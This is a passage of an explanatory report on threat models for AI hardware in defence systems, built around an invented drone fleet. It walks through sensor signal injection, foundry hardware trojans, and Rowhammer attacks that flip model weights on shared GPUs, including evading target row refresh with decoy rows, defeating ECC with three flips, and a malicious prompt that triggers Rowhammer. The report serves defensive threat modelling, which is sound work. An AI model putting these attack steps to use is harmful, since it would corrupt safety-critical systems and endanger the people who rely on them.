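# Threat Models for AI Hardware in Defence and Critical Systems: Inference Compromise, Embedded Manipulation and Sensor-Level Corruption

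## The hardware path of an AI system and the three places to attack it

The hardware path of an AI system that acts in the physical world is the chain of physical parts it depends on. Sensors turn light, radio signals or motion into numbers, memory holds the numbers, and a processor runs a trained model on them to produce an output that a person or machine acts on. An attacker who can change a number anywhere along this path may change the output without breaking into any software. Engineers write a threat model to decide which of these changes a system has to withstand. It states what they want to protect, from whom, what access the attacker has, and what assumptions they are making.

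AI security researchers, who study poisoned training data and doctored inputs, have mostly worked separately from hardware engineers, who study tampered chips, disturbed memory and stolen keys. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, places AI that runs on drones and other devices in the field at the intersection of these two areas of research. According to the paper, a model can be encrypted in storage and pass every check when the device starts, yet still be exposed in memory once it runs.

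### The example system

The worked example is an invented fleet of forty identical unmanned aircraft that an armed service flies over a border road to look for vehicles. Each aircraft carries a camera, a satellite navigation receiver and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. An onboard accelerator, a chip built to do a model's arithmetic quickly, runs a vehicle detector on the camera's images. Separate memory chips beside the accelerator hold the detector's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

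A radio link carries each detection and a small cut-out of the image to a ground station. A server there runs a larger detector on the images that the aircraft bring home. This detector shares the server's accelerator, a graphics processor (GPU), with a map-making program and a maintenance forecaster that another contractor wrote. The operator sees a box around each vehicle, a map position and a confidence score, and decides whether to send a patrol.

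The camera finds the vehicle, but the navigation and inertial sensors supply its position, so a false navigation fix can make the system place a real vehicle on the wrong road. The ground server stands in a guarded room and serves several programs. The onboard accelerator serves only one, but the aircraft carrying it can come down in hostile territory. The armed service designed none of the chips in the aircraft or the server.

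### One image, from light to detection

Light enters through the lens and falls on the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive photodiodes. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the most common type of sensor works. Each photodiode builds up an electric charge in proportion to the light that strikes it. Colour filters cover the grid in repeating blocks of four (one red, one blue, two green), so each photodiode measures a single colour. The sensor exposes and reads its rows in sequence, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns each charge into a number.

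Before that conversion, the image exists only as charges and voltages, which are hard to protect by digital means. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) used electromagnetic interference to disturb this analogue part of the sensor. The resulting bands of false colour misled object detectors without triggering conventional digital integrity checks, because a checksum computed after conversion protects whatever value the converter produced, even if that value is wrong.

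The raw numbers then travel, usually unencrypted, over a cable or circuit-board tracks to a processing unit. *Lightweight True In-Pixel Encryption with FeFET Enabled Pixel Design for Secure Imaging* (2026) notes that pixel values cross connectors and internal wiring before they reach any encryption engine, so someone with access to the wiring can copy the picture. The same conductors can also act as unintended antennas. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues study, a transmitter outside the device induces voltages on them and corrupts the pixel data in transit.

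The image signal processor comes next and turns raw values into a usable picture. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) list its usual tasks in *SoK*, a review of research on attacks against the cameras of self-driving cars. The main one is demosaicing, which estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the pixels around it. The processor may also remove noise, correct colour, reduce the number of bits per pixel, and crop or compress the picture. Because demosaicing relies on neighbouring pixels, damage spreads from one pixel to those around it. Zhang and colleagues report that when interference made whole rows disappear in transmission, the reconstruction filled in wrong colours and left strips across the image. Kühr and colleagues also describe how software at the end of the chain often sets the camera's exposure from the images it receives, so one false image can spoil the settings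 for the next.

The finished picture goes into memory, and the accelerator fetches it for inference, the running of a trained model on an input to get an output. The model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, arranged in layers. In many models a single unit of a layer, here with two inputs, computes

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where x₁ and x₂ are inputs, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and b is another learned constant. The result a is an activation, and the next layer takes it as an input. A detector repeats this arithmetic an enormous number of times per image. Software converts the last layer's numbers into boxes, labels and scores, and those above a set threshold appear on the operator's screen.

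Many kinds of chip can do this work. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, lists GPUs, Google's tensor processing units, custom circuits, and FPGAs, whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, by Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), explains that a model's weights and intermediate results generally do not fit on these accelerators. Separate memory chips therefore hold them, and a bus carries them back and forth. The weights stay fixed during inference, so if one changes in memory, the system uses the wrong weight for every later image until the error is detected or the model is reloaded. A system still in training can often recover because it constantly updates its weights.

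### How the chips reach the aircraft

Everything so far assumes that the chips do what their designers intended, which depends on many firms. Most computing devices now use chips that combine ready-made circuit blocks on one piece of silicon, according to *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025). The industry calls these purchased blocks "IPs", for intellectual property. A design house joins them to its own circuits and produces a layout, which a foundry uses to manufacture the chips. Other firms may package and test the chips, and distributors deliver them to whoever builds the circuit board.

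*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life, and notes that no standard set exists. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, includes design software vendors and the shops that turn layouts into photographic masks in the supply chain. It also observes that no single company can see the whole chain.

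The split between design and manufacture matters most for security. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that most design houses no longer own an advanced factory, so they send their layout files to a company that does. A dishonest engineer at the foundry, or anyone who intercepts the files, can alter a few logic cells in ways that are hard to detect. Software updates cannot remove such a change, which may stay effective for as long as the device is in service.

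Rekhi and colleagues hold that a malicious circuit can enter a chip only before packaging, during design, integration or manufacture. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) extends the period of risk through board assembly to depot repair and field maintenance. The two accounts are compatible. A repair depot cannot add transistors to a finished chip, but it can fit a different chip or load different firmware, the low-level software stored on the device, so the buyer of the aircraft has to consider both risks.

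### What goes into a threat model

In NIST's *threat modeling* glossary entry, the exercise is a kind of risk assessment that describes both how an attack might go and how the defence stands, for anything from a single piece of data to a whole system. Six parts are enough for the hardware path:

- **Asset:** what the defender wants to keep intact. For the aircraft this includes correct detections, secret weights, and a detector that keeps running.
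- **Attacker:** who might interfere, from a smuggler with a radio transmitter to a foreign intelligence service.
- **Access:** what the attacker can touch, and at what point in the system's life.
- **Capability:** the attacker's equipment, skill, time and knowledge.
- **Goal:** the change the attacker wants, such as one missing vehicle or a grounded fleet.
- **Trust assumption:** what the defender takes to be sound without checking it.

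The attacker's knowledge deserves more attention than it usually gets. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists it separately from goals and capabilities, and Lee and colleagues explain why it matters so much for AI hardware. An encryption chip generally runs a published algorithm, whereas AI models differ in structure, numerical precision and much else, and some of the most damaging attacks in the literature require a full copy of the victim's weights in advance. Unless a threat model states what the attacker knows, it is hard to tell whether a laboratory result applies to the aircraft.

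A usable threat model can be short, as two published examples show. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to distort a camera's images, owns commercial radio equipment and knows the camera's data protocol in detail, but cannot open the device or modify its hardware, firmware or software. In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026), an honest company designs a chip and tests it before sale. The attacker is the company's foundry or a supplier of purchased circuit blocks, who alters the circuit before fabrication so that the chip's multiply-and-add unit wears out early and causes errors during inference, long after the chip has passed its test.

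A defence against one of these attackers does not stop the other. Shielding the camera cable does not slow the ageing of a sabotaged circuit, and a factory test cannot detect a transmitter that someone switches on after the test. Calling a system secure therefore means little without a stated threat model.

Trust assumptions tend to be the weakest part of a defence. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) assumes that an accelerator chip may already contain malicious circuits, and uses a reconfigurable region within the chip to monitor it. The scheme treats that region as trustworthy, for instance because the device verifies the region's configuration at start-up. It therefore offers little to a buyer who has no independent reason to trust the region.

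### Three classes of attack

Attacks on the hardware path fall into three classes if one asks where the first false value arises and when the attacker acted.

| Class | Where the first false value arises | When the attacker acts | Instance in the example system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-level corruption | In the sensor or its wiring, before the reading reaches the model | In service, usually from outside the device | A transmitter disturbs the camera as the aircraft passes |
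| Inference compromise | In memory or in the processor, while the model runs | In service | A program on the shared ground server alters the detector's weights |
| Embedded manipulation | In a circuit that someone altered | During design, manufacture or delivery | A foundry adds a hidden circuit to the onboard accelerator |

The timing of an attack shows who could have prevented it. The flight crew and the maintainers of the ground server can act against a transmitter or a hostile program, but only the people who chose and inspected the parts could have stopped tampering by the foundry.

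The output alone rarely shows which class of attack occurred. With inputs 0.8 and 0.2, weights 2 and −1, and b equal to −0.5, the unit from the formula above computes 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.9. Suppose a high value here helps the detector recognise a wheel. If interference cuts the first input to 0.1, the sum is −0.5. If a memory fault changes the weight 2 to −2, the sum is −2.3. If a malicious circuit makes the first multiplication return 0, the sum is −0.7. In all three cases the next layer receives an activation of 0, and the operator may see an empty road. To find the cause, an investigator needs evidence from earlier in the path, such as the raw image or a fresh comparison of the weights with a trusted copy.

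These labels are a convenience, and no standards body has adopted them. Lee and colleagues also use three groups, but theirs are attacks on components outside the accelerator chip, attacks on structures inside it, and malicious circuits, with no group for sensors. Islam and colleagues class both sensor manipulation and fault injection as physical attacks. Kühr and colleagues use eight classes for cameras alone. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, use four layers and say that other divisions are possible. Readers should therefore compare threat models by the access they describe and ignore the headings.

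Some attacks do not fit neatly into one category. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built implants into the analogue circuitry of sensors, where they stay dormant until an outside physical signal, such as sound or laser light, activates them. The first false value arises in the sensor, but the attacker tampered with the sensor before it entered service. It makes sense to list this threat under both embedded manipulation, because purchasing and inspection offer the best chance to stop it, and sensor-level corruption, because the symptoms will appear in the sensor.

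A specially designed printed sheet laid over the roof of a truck can stop a detector from recognising the truck, even though the camera records the sheet faithfully, the memory is intact and the accelerator computes correctly. The model misinterprets accurate data. Kühr and colleagues accordingly class most such patterns as attacks in the physical world, separate from attacks on the sensor, while Feng and colleagues discuss them under both the spoofing of visual sensors and perception software. By the definitions used here, they fall outside all three classes. The aircraft's threat model should still name them, at least to record who is responsible for them, since hardware protection will not help. There are exceptions, as Kühr and colleagues cite work on patterns that interfere with the sensor's own pixel grid and so distort the recorded image.

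### What changes in defence and critical settings

Ordinary commercial devices face many of the same attacks. Military and other critical systems differ in who attacks them and in the consequences of a failure.

If all forty aircraft run the same model, an enemy who recovers one wreck may obtain the weights of the whole fleet. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker can use extracted weights to craft deceptive inputs that also work against the remaining aircraft. This kind of theft belongs to none of the three classes because it puts no false value on the path, but it can supply the knowledge that the more precise attacks require. The fleet's owner can cancel the lost aircraft's keys but has no way to take back the weights.

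The attacker may also be a state. Rekhi and colleagues argue that a threat grows considerably more severe when adversaries at different stages of the supply chain collude. A criminal group would struggle to arrange such collusion, but a government may be able to compel firms on its own territory to take part. A US law of December 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the department's AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The law firm Freshfields quotes the risks that the framework must address, including counterfeit parts in the supply chain and "adversarial tampering" with the systems.

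Long service adds to the exposure, because an aircraft that was sound on delivery can receive a bad component during later maintenance. A military aircraft may fly for decades, far longer than most chips stay in production, so its maintainers must find spares for chips that are no longer made. Rekhi and colleagues note that discarded chips often return to the market inside new hardware. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* adds that the origin of a part can be harder to establish during maintenance than in initial production.

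Many protections also depend on a connection. An aircraft out of radio contact cannot receive a corrected model or prove to the ground station that its software is intact. Someone has to decide beforehand what it may keep doing in that state, and caution can also do harm. Oesch and colleagues point out that a defence can do as much damage as an attacker if it grounds a drone that has nothing wrong with it or cuts off a patient's heart monitoring. If an alarm erases a device's keys, an attacker who learns how to trigger it can have them erased at a critical moment.

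Last, an attacker may need only one wrong output. Engineers usually judge a detector by its average accuracy over thousands of images, and hiding one chosen truck on one night barely changes that average. A machine that acts on its own can act on the error before anyone corrects it. Feng and colleagues trace a chain in which a laser pulse creates a phantom obstacle and the vehicle brakes hard. The example aircraft has an operator between the detection and the patrol, which helps against false alarms because the operator can look at the cut-out image. It helps much less against a missed vehicle, because the aircraft sends no box or cut-out and the operator has no particular reason to look.

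## Stating who the attacker is and what access they have

A smuggler beside the border road, a contractor whose program runs on the ground server and an intelligence service examining a crashed aircraft can all attack the same fleet, but they can do very different things to it. Engineers record these differences in attacker profiles, each of which defines a level of access and resources. When a protection passes or fails against one profile, that result applies only to that level.

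### Four profiles, from the roadside to the laboratory

In their Oak Ridge paper, Oesch and colleagues define four profiles and order them roughly by the access they require.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | In the example system |
|---|---|---|
| A1, input and query access | Choose inputs, such as what a sensor sees, and observe the outputs that the device exposes by design | A smuggler who drives trucks under the aircraft |
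| A2, software control | Control an application, a driver or the operating system, outside the trusted part of the machine | The contractor whose maintenance forecaster shares the ground server's GPU |
| A3, device capture | Hold the device, read its storage, use its debug connections, measure its power draw or electromagnetic emissions, and attempt limited fault injection (causing a deliberate physical error in a circuit or memory) | An enemy patrol that recovers a crashed aircraft |
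| A4, laboratory access | Also strip the packaging off a chip and probe the wires inside | A state laboratory that receives the wreck |

Real attackers may fit a profile only partly. The smuggler controls what the camera sees, but the detections go to the ground station, so the smuggler can observe only whether a patrol arrives. An attack that needs a score after each of thousands of attempts will not work at that rate of feedback unless the smuggler first intercepts the radio link or practises on a stolen copy of the detector.

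A higher profile also does not always include every ability of the ones below it. Software alone can trigger some faults, so an attacker with A2 access may cause physical errors without touching the machine. Oesch and colleagues cite two attacks, CLKSCREW (2017) and Plundervolt (2020), that induced faults by abusing a processor's power-management controls. Each broke a widely used trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or change. An attacker who holds a device does not automatically control its TEE.

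The example gives another reason. A laboratory that owns a wreck cannot change what another aircraft's sensors pick up in flight, but a smuggler with a transmitter can. Protecting the fleet against A4 therefore does not protect it against A1, who can still attack from the roadside.

The table does not include attackers at the foundry. Oesch and colleagues treat supply-chain compromise as a separate scenario, along with theft of the keys that sign software updates. Their main scenario assumes that the model's owner and release process are trustworthy. The separation makes sense because A1 to A4 describe what someone can do to a finished device that its owner set up honestly. A foundry engineer needs none of that access and can affect all forty aircraft with one change, made before the device exists and without going near the border.

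A thief who holds the signing key also bypasses the profiles, because the signature on a malicious update is valid and the aircraft install it.

### Why a profile needs a budget

A profile does not specify how much time the attacker has, what equipment they own or how often they can try. Oesch and colleagues hold that a meaningful security claim states these limits as a budget of queries or side-channel traces, time, equipment and captured devices. A side-channel trace is one recording of a physical signal, such as power draw, taken while a device computes.

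The number of traces matters because attackers typically average many recordings of the same computation to bring a faint signal out of the noise. If the noise is independent between traces, averaging N traces reduces it by a factor of √N. A countermeasure that makes the signal ten times weaker therefore forces the attacker to collect a hundred times as many traces, for example a million instead of ten thousand. At ten traces a second, collection time grows from about 17 minutes to about 28 hours. That would stop an attacker who has an hour alone with a parked aircraft, but it would barely delay an intelligence service that keeps a wreck for a year.

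The number of devices the attacker has captured is a separate part of their access. One proposed protection gives each aircraft a slightly different detector, so that an attack developed on one captured aircraft works less well on the others. Oesch and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as the attacker captures more devices, and they want researchers to report how results change with that number. A test that assumes one captured aircraft is weak evidence of how the protection would perform against an enemy who has recovered five.

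Some of the terms vendors use already depend on the attacker's budget. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) defines a measure as tamper-proof if it makes tampering impossible within the budget of any relevant attacker. A tamper-resistant measure raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all. A tamper-evident measure does not prevent tampering but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply.

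From a brochure that calls the onboard accelerator "tamper-resistant", a buyer learns only that some unspecified attacker lacks the resources to break it. A better claim would be that an attacker who holds two aircraft for thirty days, uses commercial measuring equipment, collects up to a million traces and does not open the chip's package cannot recover the detector's weights. A laboratory can test that claim, and a buyer can see at once that it does not cover A4.

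### Other ways to divide attackers

*A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) also uses four levels of access, but for AI services that combine several models, usually in a data centre. Remote software access means reaching the system only through the same interface as its users. Privileged software access means control of software such as the operating system. With digital hardware access, the attacker can read a chip's performance counters or run a hostile program on the same machine as the victim. Physical hardware access means full possession of the hardware.

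The data-centre scale divides attackers on shared machines more finely than the Oak Ridge one, which puts a single hostile application and a hostile operating system together under A2. It is coarser for captured devices, because physical access covers both reading a wreck's memory and probing the inside of its chips. It has no obvious place for a roadside transmitter. The data-centre scale is probably the better fit for the ground server, and the Oak Ridge profiles for the aircraft.

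More importantly, Banerjee and colleagues show how an attacker can move up from one level of access to another. In their example, an attacker with the weakest access on the scale types a malicious prompt into an AI service. The prompt exploits a bug in a software library, making the library access the same memory rows repeatedly. This flips bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. The flipped bits change the model's weights, and the model misclassifies objects.

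A similar attack could work on the ground server. If the map-making program has a bug in the code that reads map files, anyone who supplies a map file could exploit it to begin an attack. A threat model should therefore record the attacker's initial access and each further level of access the attack must gain.

Three researchers at Intel start from the thing under attack instead. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, list eight types of asset:

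- inputs
- outputs
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters, which include weights and activations
- hyperparameters, the settings that shape a model and its training
- the criteria for validating or monitoring a model
- the results of that validation or monitoring

For each asset, the defender asks which of nine capabilities a vulnerability would give an attacker. Four are ways of reading the asset, from seeing all of it to noticing when the system uses it, four are ways of writing to it, and the last is withholding it from its users. Capabilities usually weaken as they pass along a chain, so an attacker who can change an input at will can only "influence" the output.

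In the aircraft example, a transmitter that disturbs the camera can make limited changes to the input and so influence the detections. The method's main advantage is that a defender can do this analysis once and reuse it for every attack that begins with a corrupted image. Its weakness for hardware is that the label "influence", under which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues place fault injection, covers both random and carefully chosen bit flips. The label also does not show whether the attacker needs a laptop or a laboratory.

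Unlike these schemes, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, accounts for whether the attacker minds getting caught. It describes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues quote in full. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly wish to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

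The smuggler fits the minimal setting because he has little money and a lot to lose if the operator notices the interference and sends a patrol. A foundry that wants to keep its other customers fits the covert setting. The state that holds the wreck is openly adversarial, which changes which protections are worth buying. Tamper evidence can deter a foundry or a repair depot if somebody inspects the parts, but it does not protect an aircraft in enemy hands, because no inspector will see it.

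CNAS devised the three settings for chips that enforce export controls or other rules, where the adversary may be the chip's own user. They need some care when applied to the border fleet, where the user is the defender.

### What the official catalogues cover

A team writing a threat model can check it against several public catalogues, but none of them covers a hardware attack all the way from the chip to its effect, such as a truck the system fails to detect.

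*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers attacks on the model and explicitly leaves attacks on the platform that runs it to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. For predictive AI, such as a vehicle detector, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and by six capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the data it receives in use, or the source code, limited control over training labels, and the ability to send queries. The only entry under supply-chain attacks in its index is model poisoning, in which someone tampers with the model itself, so that heading has no entry for a foundry that alters a chip and leaves the model alone.

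The non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe it as a map of the steps in an attack, with common techniques for each. The defender checks whether each step of an attack could succeed against the product, then repeats this for the next attack. The researchers object that this works only if the defender can see into every part of the system. This is a serious limit for hardware, because the armed service bought its chips finished and cannot see inside them.

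MITRE's EMB3D covers embedded devices, the small computers inside machines such as aircraft and pumps. It links threats to device properties, so users who describe a device get a list of threats to consider, according to MITRE's *EMB3D Background*. The list mixes threats observed in the field with laboratory demonstrations and theoretical work, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone has carried out the attack. The latest release, in June 2026, changed only the website and documentation, according to MITRE's *Version History*. The last substantial additions date from April 2025, so anyone who relies on EMB3D should look elsewhere for newer attacks. MITRE has since added an Embedded Systems Threat Matrix for critical infrastructure and defence, which arranges attacks by tactic and technique and works alongside EMB3D, according to Intelligence Community News' *MITRE unveils Embedded Systems Threat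 Matrix*.

*Hardware Security Failure Scenarios* (Mell and Bojanova, 2024), also from NIST, gives the fullest treatment of chips. It contains 98 short scenarios, each explaining how someone could exploit a weakness, where it typically occurs and what damage could follow. Several apply directly to the example system. Software can change the scaling of a sensor's readings, so that hardware exceeds its safe limits even though the limits themselves are unchanged. Magnetic pulses can induce temporary faults in a chip. An insider at an outsourced assembly and test plant can exploit faulty debug connections to reach sensitive information. AI appears only in the label of one category of weakness, so the scenarios do not cover how a changed weight affects a detector.

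Mell and Bojanova also report that the public list of known vulnerabilities held only 131 hardware entries in February 2024, while the whole list was growing by more than 25,000 entries a year. Chips could be safer than software, but Mell and Bojanova also raise the possibility that manufacturers hesitate to admit flaws they cannot repair. The small number is therefore weak evidence that hardware attacks are rare.

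To see how far the schemes diverge, suppose that the maintenance forecaster on the ground server uses Rowhammer to change the detector's weights.

| Scheme | Where the attack goes | What the team still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Oesch and colleagues | A2, software control | The attacker's budget |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Digital hardware access, because the program runs beside the detector | How the program came to be hostile |
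| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Influence over model parameters | The access and equipment required |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Outside the taxonomy as an attack on the platform, although the result is an integrity violation | The whole hardware step |
| ATLAS | A series of steps, from first access to wrong detections | Enough knowledge of the server to judge each step |
| EMB3D | By the properties of an embedded device, which a ground server may not be | A judgement on whether the catalogue applies |
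| Mell and Bojanova | Closest to misuse of software-controlled functions to modify memory without physical access | The effect on the detector |

A machine learning team that works only from NIST's taxonomy would leave this attack to the hardware team. The hardware team, working from the failure scenarios, would record a memory fault and might never learn that the fault can make the system miss a truck.

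### A form for one attack at a time

A short form can hold what the catalogues scatter. It has six fields, and the budget belongs in the access field.

- **Location:** the part of the hardware path where the first false value arises.
- **Access:** the profile, or "supply chain", with the attacker's time, equipment, measurements and captured devices.
- **Time of insertion:** when the attacker makes the change, which may be years before it takes effect.
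- **Goal:** the result the attacker wants. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that it need not be a wrong answer. Slowing the system down, or flooding its operators with false alarms, may serve just as well.
- **Persistence:** how long the change lasts, and what removes it.
- **Knowledge of the model:** what the attacker knows, and how they found out.

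Below is the form for three attacks on the example system. The budgets are invented, as they would be in a first draft.

| Field | Transmitter disturbs the camera | Forecaster changes the ground detector's weights | Foundry adds a hidden circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Camera and cable of one aircraft | GPU memory in the ground server | Onboard accelerator in all forty aircraft |
| Access | A1 for inputs only; commercial radio equipment, one camera of the same type to practise on, a few weeks | A2; one ordinary program on the server, six months | Supply chain; the chip's layout, a state's resources, one chance to alter it |
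| Time of insertion | In service, as the aircraft passes | In service, while the forecaster runs | At manufacture, before the first flight |
| Goal | Hide one truck for one minute | Hide one type of truck in every image | Make detectors fail across the fleet |
| Persistence | Ends soon after transmission stops | Lasts until someone reloads the weights; the program can then repeat it | Lasts for the life of the chip |
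| Knowledge of the model | None; needs the camera's data protocol | Full copy of the weights; source unknown | None; the service trained the detector later |

The form is useful for catching fields that contradict each other. The foundry's engineer alters the chip before the armed service has trained the detector, so the engineer cannot know which weights matter for trucks. A crude goal such as widespread failure does not require that knowledge. If a colleague changes the goal to "hide one chosen truck", the fields conflict unless someone can explain how the circuit would recognise the truck. The attacker might send the circuit a signal at the right moment, but that would require a second attacker near the road, with a separate budget.

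The second attack also has a gap, because its entry reads "Source unknown". That is acceptable in a draft, but nobody should rank the threat until they have replaced it.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the model

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For example, the attacker may know how the layers fit together but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests as a way of examining a system against the worst case, which is a good reason to run them. But it is a mistake to copy the result into a threat model without the assumption that the attacker knows everything about the model. Without that assumption, "A few flipped bits can blind the detector" suggests that any program on the server could do it.

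Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories warn that attacks from the academic literature are often far removed from operational conditions and may fail in real situations, but they do not conclude that AI is safe. They think attackers who already have access to a system can often damage its AI more easily by conventional means than with mathematically optimised inputs.

An attacker also needs some form of access to learn a model's weights. Smith and Ingram cite the 2021 Hermes attack, in which an attacker with physical access to a machine extracted an entire model from the unencrypted traffic to its GPU. If the contractor got the ground detector's weights this way, somebody had to enter the guarded room, so the attack needs physical access as well as software control. If the armed service gave the contractor a copy for testing, the attack needs no break-in. The term "white-box" covers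 both cases, although they call for different precautions.

An attacker who captures an aircraft gets the weights of its small onboard detector, but not those of the larger detector on the ground server. Oesch and colleagues note that deceptive inputs built from the stolen weights may still fool the larger detector. A list of which bits to flip will not work on it, because the list refers to particular weights in the onboard model.

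The opposite error is to state that the model is secret and rely on that. If forty identical aircraft carry the same onboard detector, defenders can no longer assume it is secret once one of them crashes in hostile territory.

### Trusting the chip supplier by default

In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and joined online platforms that sold military-grade chips. When it requested part numbers that matched no real component, it received at least 40 offers from vendors in China and obtained bogus parts from a handful of them (Levine, 2020, *The Die is Cast*). The test is old, and because it concerned sellers of parts, it is not evidence about sabotage at foundries. It does show that a buyer who relies on a vendor's description of a chip can be badly misled.

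Threat models usually trust suppliers implicitly, listing outsiders who might attack but never mentioning the companies that made the parts. Banerjee and colleagues avoid this by naming the hardware manufacturer as a party whose trustworthiness has to be settled in the threat model, since a hidden circuit can undermine every asset in the system. Mell and Bojanova include a scenario in which attackers can compromise a chip because one of its many purchased circuit blocks is untrustworthy.

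Security features on the chip do not remove the need to specify the attacker and their access either. CNAS observes that manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who physically possesses the hardware. If the suspected attacker is the foundry, it also made the circuits that perform the security checks, so those could be compromised too.

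The armed service has to trust some suppliers, because it cannot build its own chips from raw materials. It can still state and justify its assumptions about components whose making it cannot see, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ask defenders to do. For the onboard accelerator, that means one line each for the design house, the firms behind the purchased circuit blocks, the foundry, the packaging and test plant, the distributor and the repair depot. Each line takes the form "we trust this firm not to do this, because". For the distributor, the reason might be that the service buys only from the manufacturer's authorised sellers and tests a sample from each delivery. For the foundry, the reason may be that no other factory can make the chip. That is a poor reason for trust, and whoever decides whether to accept the chip should see it in writing.

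## Assessing whether an attacker can cause faults in memory or processors

In one attack from the draft threat model, the maintenance forecaster on the ground server changes the vehicle detector's weights. The forecaster is an ordinary program with no permission to access the detector's memory, so it would have to cause a physical error there. Whether it can depends on the type of memory, the error correction, and settings that the server's owner may never have checked. Since 2025, experiments on Nvidia graphics cards have produced enough evidence to assess this attack in some detail.

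### How reading one row of memory changes another

Computers keep their working data in DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell by reading its value and writing it back. GDDR6, the type of DRAM on many graphics cards, refreshes every row of cells within 32 milliseconds.

To read a single value, the chip opens, or "activates", the whole row that contains it. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak charge faster. One activation does no harm, but thousands within one refresh period can change the charge in a weak cell enough that the next refresh reads the wrong bit and writes it back at full strength. The error then stays until a program overwrites it.

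This effect is called Rowhammer. The attacker reads only their own program's memory, so the operating system has no forbidden access to block.

Newer memory tends to need fewer activations because its cells are smaller and closer together. *GDDRHammer*, a study of 25 Nvidia cards by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites minimums of about 139,000 activations for DDR3 computer memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones and embedded devices.

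Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, a circuit inside the memory chip that monitors for rows activated unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The circuit can track only a few rows at once, so an attacker who also activates many decoy rows may cause it to refresh the decoys' neighbours instead of the targeted row. According to Hu and colleagues, an earlier attack of this kind again caused bit flips on roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules.

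The DDR5 and GDDR6 standards also define a stronger mechanism, refresh management, which gives a busy chip extra time for refreshes. But according to studies that Hu and colleagues cite, current processors with DDR5 do not use it. An assessor who sees on a data sheet that a chip supports refresh management must still check whether the machine enables it.

### Why three flips can defeat error correction

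Error-correcting code (ECC) repairs a flipped bit when a program reads the data, rather than preventing the flip. This requires the memory to store extra bits alongside the data. In a simple example, the memory stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000, 1 becomes 1111, and no other pattern is valid.

| Flips in a stored 0000 | Pattern in memory | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Changes it to 0000, the nearest valid pattern, which is right |
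| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally near |
| Three | 0111 | Changes it to 1111, the nearest valid pattern, which is wrong |

If an attacker flips three of the four bits that separate one valid pattern from another, the error-correction decoder flips the fourth and records a successful repair. It does this because it picks the nearest valid pattern, on the assumption that a few flips are more likely than many. That assumption normally holds for stray radiation, which rarely hits the same small block twice, but it is unreliable when someone is causing flips deliberately.

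Practical codes follow the same rule with far fewer extra bits. The common kind, known as SECDED, corrects one flip per block and detects two. Nvidia has not disclosed which code its workstation cards use. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from the errors they provoked that eight check bits protect each block of 128 bits. This inference may be incomplete, since a SECDED code needs nine check bits to detect every double flip in 128 data bits. If Nvidia does use eight, some double flips could also go undetected.

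### From eight flips to control of the host computer

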